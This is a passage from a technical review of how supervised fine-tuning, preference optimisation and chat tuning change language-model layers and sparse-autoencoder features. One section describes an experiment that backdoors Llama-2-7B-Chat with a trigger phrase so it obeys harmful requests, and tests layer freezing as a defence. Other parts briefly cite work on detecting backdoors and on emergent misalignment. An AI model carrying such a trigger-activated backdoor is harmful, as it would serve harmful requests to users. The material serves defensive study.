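Zhao, Gong and colleagues swapped layers between base and SFT models in both directions, one block at a time. If the last layers held most of what SFT taught, moving them into the base model should carry over much of the new behaviour. On MMLU with OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

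On 1,000 questions, these differences would amount to one, two and three answers. The researchers report the same trend across several datasets and models, but effects this small are weak evidence of where the learned behaviour is located. MMLU is also a poor test of this, since a base model can pick the right multiple-choice answer without having learned to follow instructions.

The selective-tuning test gives larger effects. The researchers divided each model into five equal segments and trained LoRA updates in some of them, while keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. These are the reported accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

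| Model | All layers | Middle segments | One end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | not given | 0.135 (last fifth) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (second fifth) | not given |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (middle three fifths) | 0.22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third fifths) | 0.25 (first fifth) |

The best segments differ between models, and choosing the best setting after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage. Still, dividing OLMo2-13B more finely, into tenths, gave a similar curve on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. The layers that drift most are evidently not the best ones to train.

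Zhao, Gong and colleagues conclude that training overwrites old information in the top layers, while the middle layers absorb new information without losing the old. Their direct evidence is slight. They measured the perplexity of OLMo2-13B (how poorly it predicts text) on a set of instructions. It was 14.53 before tuning, 14.54 after tuning the middle layers, 14.65 after tuning the last fifth of the layers and 14.70 after tuning all layers. This order fits their conclusion, but the values differ by only about 1 per cent.

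Late changes may also depend on early ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another, split at about 60 per cent of the depth. The test looks at the first token on which the base and instruct models disagree. It measures the margin $Y$, the raw score (logit) of the instruct model's preferred token minus that of the base model's. With early layers $U$ and late layers $L$ from the base model $B$ or the instruct model $D$, the effect of replacing the late layers is

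$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

Across five pairs of models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, $\Delta_B$ averaged 0.76 logits and $\Delta_D$ averaged 2.44. The instruct model's late layers were thus about three times as effective when given input from its own early layers. Measuring only drift would show a large change near the output but could miss the smaller early changes it depends on.

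Not every kind of tuning creates this dependence. The late layers of OpenMath2, which was tuned for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B, added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's early layers and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own. In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses, one to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes. Training on the codes made the late layers more dependent on the early ones, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because the early layers had to learn to recognise the codes.

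Other behaviours depend on changes further from the output. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base and post-trained models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although simple probes could still separate the two kinds of text. By joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, Laubrock traced this change to weights in the early layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, an open Swiss model. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several base models through changes in the middle layers. Safety tuning appears to alter earlier layers too.

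### Task information in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, an older study of instruction tuning, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) had already found the largest changes in the middle of the network. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of more than 60 language tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, and trained a separate specialist copy for each task. At every layer, they used CKA to measure how similar the base and instruction-tuned models were to each specialist on its own task.

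The base model's resemblance to the specialists generally declined with depth and varied a good deal between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection but was low for translation and summarisation. The instruction-tuned model behaved differently in three ranges of layers:

- In layers 1 to 9, it often resembled the specialists less than the base model did. The researchers interpret these as shared layers, which learned general representations for many tasks.
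- In layers 10 to 15, it became very similar to all the specialists, and its activations began to form clearer clusters by task.
- In layers 16 to 32, the similarity remained high, though somewhat lower than before.

The explanation for the early layers is uncertain. The mixed model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for at most 10,000, so its early layers may have moved away from theirs because it trained longer. The three ranges also did not appear on seven tasks held out of training, where the researchers found no distinct transition in the middle. The study covers one model, tuned with LoRA.

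These results are compatible with the sharp drop near the output because the two studies measure different things. Zhao, Gong and colleagues compare the instruct model with its base. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen compare both models with a specialist, so their measure detects changes that bring the model closer to specialised performance on a task. For example, a new style of greeting could change the last layers a lot without making the model more like a translation specialist.

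The geometry of CKA limits how far the two results can diverge. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity matrices, so the angles among three models must obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that, on the same texts, an instruct model has a CKA of 0.98 with its base and 0.95 with a specialist, which correspond to angles of 11 and 18 degrees. The angle between the base and the specialist can then be anywhere from 7 to 30 degrees, a CKA between 0.99 and 0.87. Tuning could therefore raise the similarity to a specialist from 0.87 to 0.95 at a layer where the base and instruct models appear nearly identical.

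The studies also use different tokens. The 2024 study uses only the last token of the instruction, where the model is about to answer, while the ACL study averages over all tokens in the text. If tuning moves only the last 10 of 250 token vectors, each by 5 units in the same direction, the average moves by 0.2 units.

Changes often concentrate at a few token positions. When Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints, those from the question and answer prompt after the text transferred the change in authorship judgments from the middle layers onwards, but those from the text itself did not. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined three layers of models that write out their arithmetic and found the largest changes in the late layer, at the position just before the model states the digit to carry.

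### How the answer depends on the text

The choice of text can determine whether late layers appear to change, even with the same measure and token. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) scores two layers by how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours they share. With 2,048 texts, two unrelated layers would share about 0.5 per cent of neighbours.

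Wolfram and Schein compared the layers of Gemma-2-9B with those of its instruct version. On web text, corresponding layers matched closely at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow detailed instructions, the early layers still matched, but the later ones were much less similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that early layers handle tasks needed with or without tuning, such as parsing the input. They also note that Google might have trained only the later layers, which would produce the same pattern.

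Merchant and colleagues had seen a similar effect in BERT, where fine-tuning changed the representations of text from the training task far more than those of Wikipedia sentences. A model's activations change more on inputs it has learned to respond to differently, and can stay much the same on ordinary prose.

Post-training can change a model's representations of questions more than its representations of answers. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that an instruct model's representations had an average similarity to the base model's of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for answers. For a distilled model, trained to imitate another model's output, the figures were 0.808 and 0.892. The paper presents this as evidence that post-training mainly changes how models process questions rather than the facts they store, although similarity scores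 alone can't establish that.

A high neighbour score can reflect a superficial feature that both models happen to encode. When Wolfram and Schein gave models strings of random characters, the early and late layers of different models still agreed on many neighbours, because those layers matched strings by their last few characters. It helps to compare all pairs of layers, since the best matches came from similar depths on web text but not on random strings.

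### When a model reads its own replies

As an instruct model answers, it processes the tokens it has already written as well as the prompt. G. and Lindsey compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B by tracking their directions for eight quantities. On web text, the instruct model's directions stayed close to the base model's for seven of the eight, but on its own replies all eight rotated. They measured this at layer 21 of 80, but the rotation is not specific to that layer. Across the whole network, the average cosine between the base model's directions on web text and the instruct model's directions on its own replies is close to zero.

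The exception on web text is the model's uncertainty just before it read the latest token. The representation of this quantity also has a low CKA, 0.19, so it has changed in shape as well as direction.

For the model's own replies, CKA at layer 21 is at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, which G. and Lindsey take to mean that the representations rotate but largely keep their shape. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each comparison uses only a few dozen averages, arranged along a smooth curve from low values to high. Two smooth curves ordered by the same quantity will usually have similar patterns of distances, even if they have little else in common. The paper's main text also reports lower CKA values, from 0.2 to 0.5, between the base model and the instruct model on its own replies.

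A study that uses only fixed web text could thus report little drift in a model that processes conversations very differently. G. and Lindsey's activation comparison can't show how much of that difference comes from training, because it doesn't include the base model run on the instruct model's replies.

They did include that condition when they measured uncertainty about the next token. They collected replies to 20 prompts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other instruct models, then ran both the base and instruct Llama on the same transcripts. The instruct model was clearly more certain on its own replies than on another model's, while the base model showed almost no difference. Since the text was identical, post-training must have caused the contrast. Ordinary web text would not have revealed it. A sound test can therefore use the same text for both models, as long as it includes recorded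 conversations from the instruct model.

A rotated direction may still have little effect on the output. G. and Lindsey pushed the instruct model's activations along the direction for its uncertainty, across nearly the full range they had observed. The model's actual uncertainty in chat changed by only 0.04 nats (a unit of information), against a range of 0.93. The effect was much larger when they pushed along the direction for how surprising the latest token was.

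### Predicting which layers will change

If drift were predictable before training, developers could watch or protect the layers most at risk. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, claim that one can identify these layers from the model as it stands before fine-tuning. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate its average CKA with the $k$ layers on either side:

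$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j\neq 0}}^{k} \mathrm{CKA}\big(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\big).$$

A low value means the representation changes quickly in that part of the network. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the largest changes fall between layers 8 and 14. This is close to the range where Zhao, Ziser and Cohen saw task information increase in a model with the same architecture.

To check the prediction, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models on each of five datasets, then restored groups of five layers in each tuned model to their originals and measured how much the test loss rose. A large rise means the changes in those layers mattered to the new task, whether or not the activations had moved far. Restoring layers with low $\delta_\ell$ generally caused the largest rises, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97. The ranking of layers was fairly consistent across datasets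 for the same model.

These correlations overstate the amount of independent evidence. Neighbouring groups share four of their five layers, so both curves are smooth, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. The agreement across datasets is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because $\delta_\ell$ hardly depends on the dataset. The method never centres a group on the outermost layers, so it is poorly suited to detecting a change confined to the last one or two layers.

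More importantly, the five models had already been instruction-tuned. For the Llama-2-7B base model, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, a range that unrelated rankings of 28 layers can easily produce. The method may help someone before further fine-tuning of a chat model, but there is no evidence that it can predict which layers of a base model will change during its first instruction tuning.

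Liu and colleagues also tested whether freezing the predicted layers would prevent harmful changes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. With all layers trainable, the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time. Freezing the five layers with the lowest $\delta_\ell$ reduced this to 9 per cent, while freezing the five with the highest reduced it to 17.7 per cent. However, the low-scoring layers also learned fastest in ordinary fine-tuning, so freezing them may have weakened the attack by slowing all learning.

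## Whether the features of the base model survive chat tuning

Similarity scores show how much a layer has changed, but not which concepts. After tuning, a model may answer differently because it has learned new concepts or because it now uses existing ones in different contexts. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

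### Testing a base autoencoder on the instruct model

An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then adds up one fixed vector for each active feature. In the TopK version, only the $k$ largest strengths remain:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

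The autoencoder is trained to make its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the activation $x$. Perhaps 100 of its 65,536 features are active at once, so each tends to specialise, for instance in Python code. To test whether the features survive tuning, researchers freeze an autoencoder trained on the base model and run the instruct model's activations through it. Reusing a linear probe after an update is a similar test, but the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation rather than detect one property.

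The usual measure of reconstruction error is the share of variance left unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A reconstruction error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$. The error rises if tuning adds a direction that no small set of base features can express. But a new direction with little variance barely affects the error, even if later layers depend on that direction.

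Recovered prediction loss measures the effect on the output. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the loss with the loss when they set the activation to zero:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This score is generous, because zeroing a whole layer severely damages the model's predictions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, zeroing layer 16 raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. A recovery of 95 per cent therefore means a loss of 2.13, and the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than the intact model does.

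In 2024 tests on Mistral, an autoencoder trained on the base model gave nearly the same loss in the instruct model as one trained on the instruct model itself, though it needed more active features. The researchers had to exclude the largest activations because they transferred badly. These made up under 1 per cent of the total and occurred mostly at the start-of-text marker and line breaks. Training the base autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed this problem, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and instruct weights differ more than usual. At the time, the researchers took the successes as a sign that the activations of most base and instruct models are very similar.

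### Old features in new contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the features persist but tuning changes when and how strongly they fire. They trained autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B parameters), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), using layers at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of each model's depth.

Within the base model, unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent when the researchers switched from web text to chat conversations. Switching to the instruct model on the same conversations added only another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the loss in reconstruction came from the change in text. An autoencoder trained on the instruct model did about 9 per cent better than the one transferred from the base model, despite having a quarter of the training tokens. Qwen2.5 showed almost no loss, which the researchers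 attribute to conversations in its pretraining data.

None of these layers is near the output, where base and instruct activations differ most. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also tested the deepest layer of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating them from left to right. The base autoencoder transferred well at five depths up to layer 23 but not at layer 27.

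To check that transfer didn't simply reflect unchanged activations, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of the total. They then calculated an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

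MSE is the mean squared error, and $F$ is the set of features active in each model. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base autoencoder's output was closer to the instruct activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, the models shared between 18 and 67 on the same token.

These results are consistent with old features firing differently, but they don't rule out new ones. The autoencoder's error is still 30 to 70 per cent as large as the drift, so that error could include a new direction. The feature overlap also needs a baseline. When 65,536 features share a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, many point in similar directions, and even a small random change to an activation can replace one feature with a neighbour. Randomly perturbing the base activations by the same amount as the drift would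 show how much of the turnover is specific to tuning.

The refusal experiment is more direct. The researchers computed the refusal direction of the Gemma-2-2B instruct model and tried to rebuild it from features in the base model's autoencoder. They did this first with the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests in the instruct model, then with the 64 whose activation rose most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets.

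| Result with 64 features | Chosen in the instruct model | Chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

All the responses to harmful requests had been safe before the intervention, so features that already existed in the base model can control refusal. They don't fully account for it, because a cosine of 0.51 covers only 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be many more base-model features or something new. Using more features wouldn't show which, since 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions can reproduce almost any direction if enough of them are active.

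The small overlap between the lists is also hard to interpret because some of the difference may come from the input format. The instruct model received each request in its chat format, while the base model received it followed by a plain line break.

### One dictionary for both models

A base autoencoder can express the instruct model's activations only in terms of base features, so it can't identify a new one. A crosscoder, a method from Anthropic, learns a single dictionary from both models' activations on the same text:

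$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature has one strength $f_j$, computed from both activations, and a separate decoder vector for each model. If a concept exists only in the instruct model, its base vector should shrink to zero, since any other value would add error to the base reconstruction. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

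$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert)} + 1\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature has a value that is near 0 if the feature is base-only, near 0.5 if it is shared, and near 1 if it is chat-only. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most of those concepts were also present in the base model.

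### How the L1 loss creates false novelties

The original crosscoder keeps the number of active features down by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big).$$

The penalty grows with the strength of a feature's contribution, so it can reduce a weak contribution to zero. Suppose the concept of a joke contributes 5 units to the instruct model's activation and 0.8 units to the base model's. For simplicity, let the error be half the squared distance and set $\mu = 1$. If the crosscoder reconstructs $s$ units of a true contribution $a$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-s)^2 + s$. The loss is lowest at $s = a - 1$, or at $s = 0$ if $a$ is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 4 units in the instruct model and none in the base model. The concept counts as chat-only, although the base model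 represents it at 16 per cent of the instruct model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

A second artefact, Latent Decoupling, can arise even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has strength $\alpha$ and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. One shared feature incurs a sparsity penalty of $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$. A base-only feature plus a chat-only feature incurs the same penalty, $\alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1) = 2\alpha$, and reconstructs both activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared feature over the pair.

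If the concept fires on partly different texts in the two models, splitting it into one feature per model takes two dictionary features instead of three. A faithful account would have separate features for texts where the concept fires in both models, only in the base model, and only in the instruct model.

The BatchTopK loss removes the penalty on activation strength. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes the joke feature's base vector to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because the pair would use two of the $nk$ activations when a single feature would need only one.

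To check the features individually, the researchers used a method they call Latent Scaling. For each one, they found the multiple $\beta$ of its instruct vector that best fits a set of target activations $y_i$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2.$$

Researchers fitted a scaling factor for each feature in both models and divided the base value by the instruct value. The ratio is near 0 for features specific to the instruct model and near 1 for features the models share. Fitting to the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained detects shrinkage, and fitting to the reconstruction detects decoupling. Most chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed these checks, while most from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

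| Features in Gemma 2 2B | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same artefacts. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma also contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. This supports the account in *Feature Drift*, since the models represent a concept along nearly the same direction but use it in different contexts.

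### The chat-specific features that remain

Many of the surviving features have clear meanings. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a prejudiced remark about French people, while another does the reverse. A third fires when the user states something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. A fourth has an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to jokes or to the length of answer the user wants.

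About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat format's marker tokens. A base model's training data contains few conversations in this format, so these features may represent the format as much as new concepts.

The surviving features also affect what the model writes. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the instruct model's later layers. They compared the predictions with the instruct model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the half with the higher scores closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent.

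The figure of 134 chat-only features may undercount or overcount new concepts. BatchTopK can miss chat-only features because it favours shared ones. A feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Some of the 134 may also be old features that now fire in new contexts, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish these from newly learned features.

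Shared features may still change during chat tuning, because they are classified as shared only by the lengths of their base and instruct vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, about 39 per cent of shared features had a cosine of 0.9 or less between the two vectors, which is an angle of about 26 degrees or more.

The effect of tuning on features also depends on the type of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare a base model with versions tuned by SFT and by reinforcement learning. In both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, SFT produced many features strongly specific to the tuned model, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer.

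### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Over whole replies, the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference between the models closed only about 60 per cent of the gap in predictions. The part it failed to reconstruct closed about as much by itself, so the crosscoder was missing a great deal that affects behaviour. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried a simpler method. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on

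$$\Delta x = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}.$$

A difference autoencoder is trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Anything the models have in common cancels out before training, so the features describe only what changed. The input is also half the size of a crosscoder's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M and reports 960 numbers per token for the difference autoencoder and 1,920 for the crosscoder.

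On Gemma 2 2B, the difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the gap, and its error closed 30 per cent. (KL divergence isn't additive, so the figures needn't sum to 100.) A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent, so the advantage doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The full version explained 82 per cent of the variance in its input, compared with 91 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the instruct model alone, yet its features captured more of the change in behaviour. Some of the difference between the models may be noise with no effect on the output.

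Subtraction also discards the information needed to decide whether a feature is new. An existing feature that rises from 2 units to 5 gives the same difference as a new feature that rises from 0 to 3 along the same direction. Difference autoencoders are therefore better suited to finding which changes matter than to showing whether a change comes from an existing feature or a new one.

Dumas and colleagues also searched Gemma 2 2B for features of a base autoencoder that fire more strongly in the instruct model. *Feature Drift* predicts that such features exist, and its refusal experiment found some in the same pair of models. But the features that Dumas and colleagues found had no clear meaning. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including interference from the chat markers and a base autoencoder that was too small or had too little training.

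### What further SFT does to existing features

In May 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported that fine-tuning changed features much more than raw activations. The experiments started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, so the results concern later fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat. Separate copies of the model were trained on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools.

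After training on sentence pairs, the raw activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity between the lists of feature strengths before and after training had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the two similarities were 0.996 and 0.874.

This contrast can arise without hidden rewriting. Suppose 90 per cent of each activation's squared length is a component that all tokens share and that training doesn't change. An overall cosine of 0.96 then implies a cosine of only 0.6 for the rest of the activation, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. An autoencoder can remove much of the shared component through its bias. It also sets weak features to zero, so a small shift can switch a feature on or off.

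To find the features most affected, the study next identified the main directions of change at each layer, moved the original activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. For the refusal task, it lists 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas the other tasks have at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. It concludes that safety tuning mostly disrupts early layers.

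The counts are weak evidence for this, and the cosines are evidence against it. The method takes the top 10 features for every direction with an unusually high number of switches, so the counts of 30 and 10 only mean that three directions passed the threshold at layer 7 and one at layer 22. After refusal training, the feature strengths had a cosine of 0.898 with the originals at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer changed more. Refusal training also changed layer 7 slightly less than training on mathematics or sentence pairs did.

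Many of the switched features seem unrelated to the task. At layer 22, five of the 20 switched features were about computer code after mathematics training, as were four of the 10 after sentence-pair training. The study does not report how common code features are in the whole dictionary.

The result also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. At layer 22 after tool training, 42.5 per cent of the switched features concerned unrelated trivia when the dictionary had 16,384 features, compared with 12 per cent when it had 262,144. A small dictionary has to combine several concepts in one feature, so some of the apparent damage to unrelated concepts probably comes from the autoencoder.

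### Why narrow fine-tunes are easier to read

Chat tuning changes a model in many ways at once, so researchers often test these methods on models with one narrow, known change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that such a change can produce a strong signal. One of its models, Qwen2.5-7B, had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated the average change in its activations on unrelated web text into tokens, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

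A model that trains only on documents about baking can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test whether this causes the traces, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* removes the constant shift by replacing the tuned model's activation along the shift's direction with the base model's. This raised loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It lowered loss on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift were overfitting, but raised it slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

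Mixing even 4,000 ordinary documents with 40,000 narrow ones greatly reduced the traces, and in Llama 3.2 1B they dropped to the level of an untuned model. The Llama model also learned the intended false facts less well, so part of the reduction came from weaker training.

The same method detected few or no traces of chat tuning. Chat-tuning data are varied, and many of the effects depend on the request. Suppose chat tuning adds 50 units along some direction for harmful requests and nothing for other text. If one web passage in 1,000 contains such a request, the average change is 0.05 units. A narrow fine-tune that adds 5 units to every passage produces an average change 100 times as large, although its effect on a harmful request is only a tenth as strong.

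Success on narrow fine-tunes is a poor guide to a method's success on chat tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a loss term that favours directions that differ between the models, and it reliably finds the features behind the new behaviour. But its tests use narrowly tuned models: false facts, emergent misalignment, preferences learned from unrelated data, and a game of hiding a secret word. The narrow signal can even mask the effects of chat tuning. *Narrow Finetuning* compared narrowly tuned chat models with their original base models, so that the difference included all of post-training, and its AI agent identified the narrow topic about as well as before.

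## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation compared from the same base model

Public instruct models are poorly suited to comparing training methods, because developers usually combine several methods and rarely document all the data. A cleaner test is to train separate copies of one base model. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, training some copies with SFT, some with DPO, and some with SFT followed by DPO. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck repeating the same words, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they trained some copies to show more of it ("up") and others to show less ("down").

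Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, while "reward optimization" mostly reweights an existing representation. In the terms used earlier, SFT moves the subspace, and reward optimisation changes its occupancy or readout.

### From neurons to a subspace

The measurement starts with labelled responses. For repetition, the researchers used 1,368 looping responses and 1,368 ordinary ones. For sycophancy, they used 3,480 pairs of truthful and sycophantic replies to remarks such as "All smartphones are spying on us all the time." A larger Llama model successfully marked the phrase that takes a stance in 6,678 of the 6,960 replies.

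The researchers then record the neurons inside the MLPs. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. For each neuron $j$, they average two quantities over the loop or the marked phrase. One is the activation $h_j$, and the other is a score for how much the neuron contributes to its layer's output:

$$c_j = \frac{|h_j| \, \lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream, and $o$ is the MLP's full output at that token. A very active neuron with a short output vector therefore gets a low score.

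Next, a linear classifier learns to distinguish the looping or sycophantic phrases from the ordinary phrases and the surrounding text. An L1 penalty sets most of its weights to zero, and the researchers keep only the neurons with positive weights. In the base model, this leaves 26 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. The researchers don't standardise the inputs, so a neuron with large values needs only a small weight and is more likely to keep a nonzero one.

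The last step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the selected neurons vary most. The researchers keep enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the variance, and these span the behaviour's subspace. They repeat the procedure at each saved checkpoint and compare the resulting subspace with the base model's.

To test whether the subspace affects behaviour, the researchers amplified or reduced each model's activity within it. Going from the strongest reduction to the strongest amplification raised repetition in all 23 models tested, by 0.119 on average. The rise was only 0.033 in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the training experiments, so the causal evidence for that model is weak. Its repetition rate was already about 0.9, which left little room for an increase.

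### How far each method moved the subspace

| Training | Overlap with base | Mean angle | Fisher retention | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT up | 0.693 | 27.8° | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| Repetition, SFT down | 0.711 | 25.8° | 0.942 | 0.920 |
| Repetition, DPO up | 0.960 | 3.6° | 1.096 | 0.918 |
| Repetition, DPO down | 0.920 | 7.2° | 1.049 | 0.885 |
| Repetition, SFT then DPO up | 0.598 | 36.1° | 0.900 | 0.967 |
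| Repetition, SFT then DPO down | 0.604 | 35.2° | 0.705 | 0.596 |
| Sycophancy, SFT up | 0.773 | 24.7° | 0.966 | 0.886 |
| Sycophancy, SFT down | 0.804 | 22.0° | 0.814 | 0.442 |
| Sycophancy, DPO up | 0.938 | 10.1° | 0.998 | 0.370 |
| Sycophancy, DPO down | 0.939 | 9.7° | 0.995 | 0.342 |
| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO up | 0.721 | 29.0° | 0.885 | 0.851 |
| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO down | 0.695 | 30.9° | 0.819 | 0.389 |

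Across the four runs that started from the base model, DPO kept a mean overlap of 0.939 with the base subspace, with a mean angle of 7.64°. SFT kept a mean overlap of 0.745, with a mean angle of 25.07°. DPO after SFT ended further from the base subspace than SFT alone in all four cases, with an average overlap of 0.65.

The DPO loss explains why there was no return. For a request $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it is

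$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

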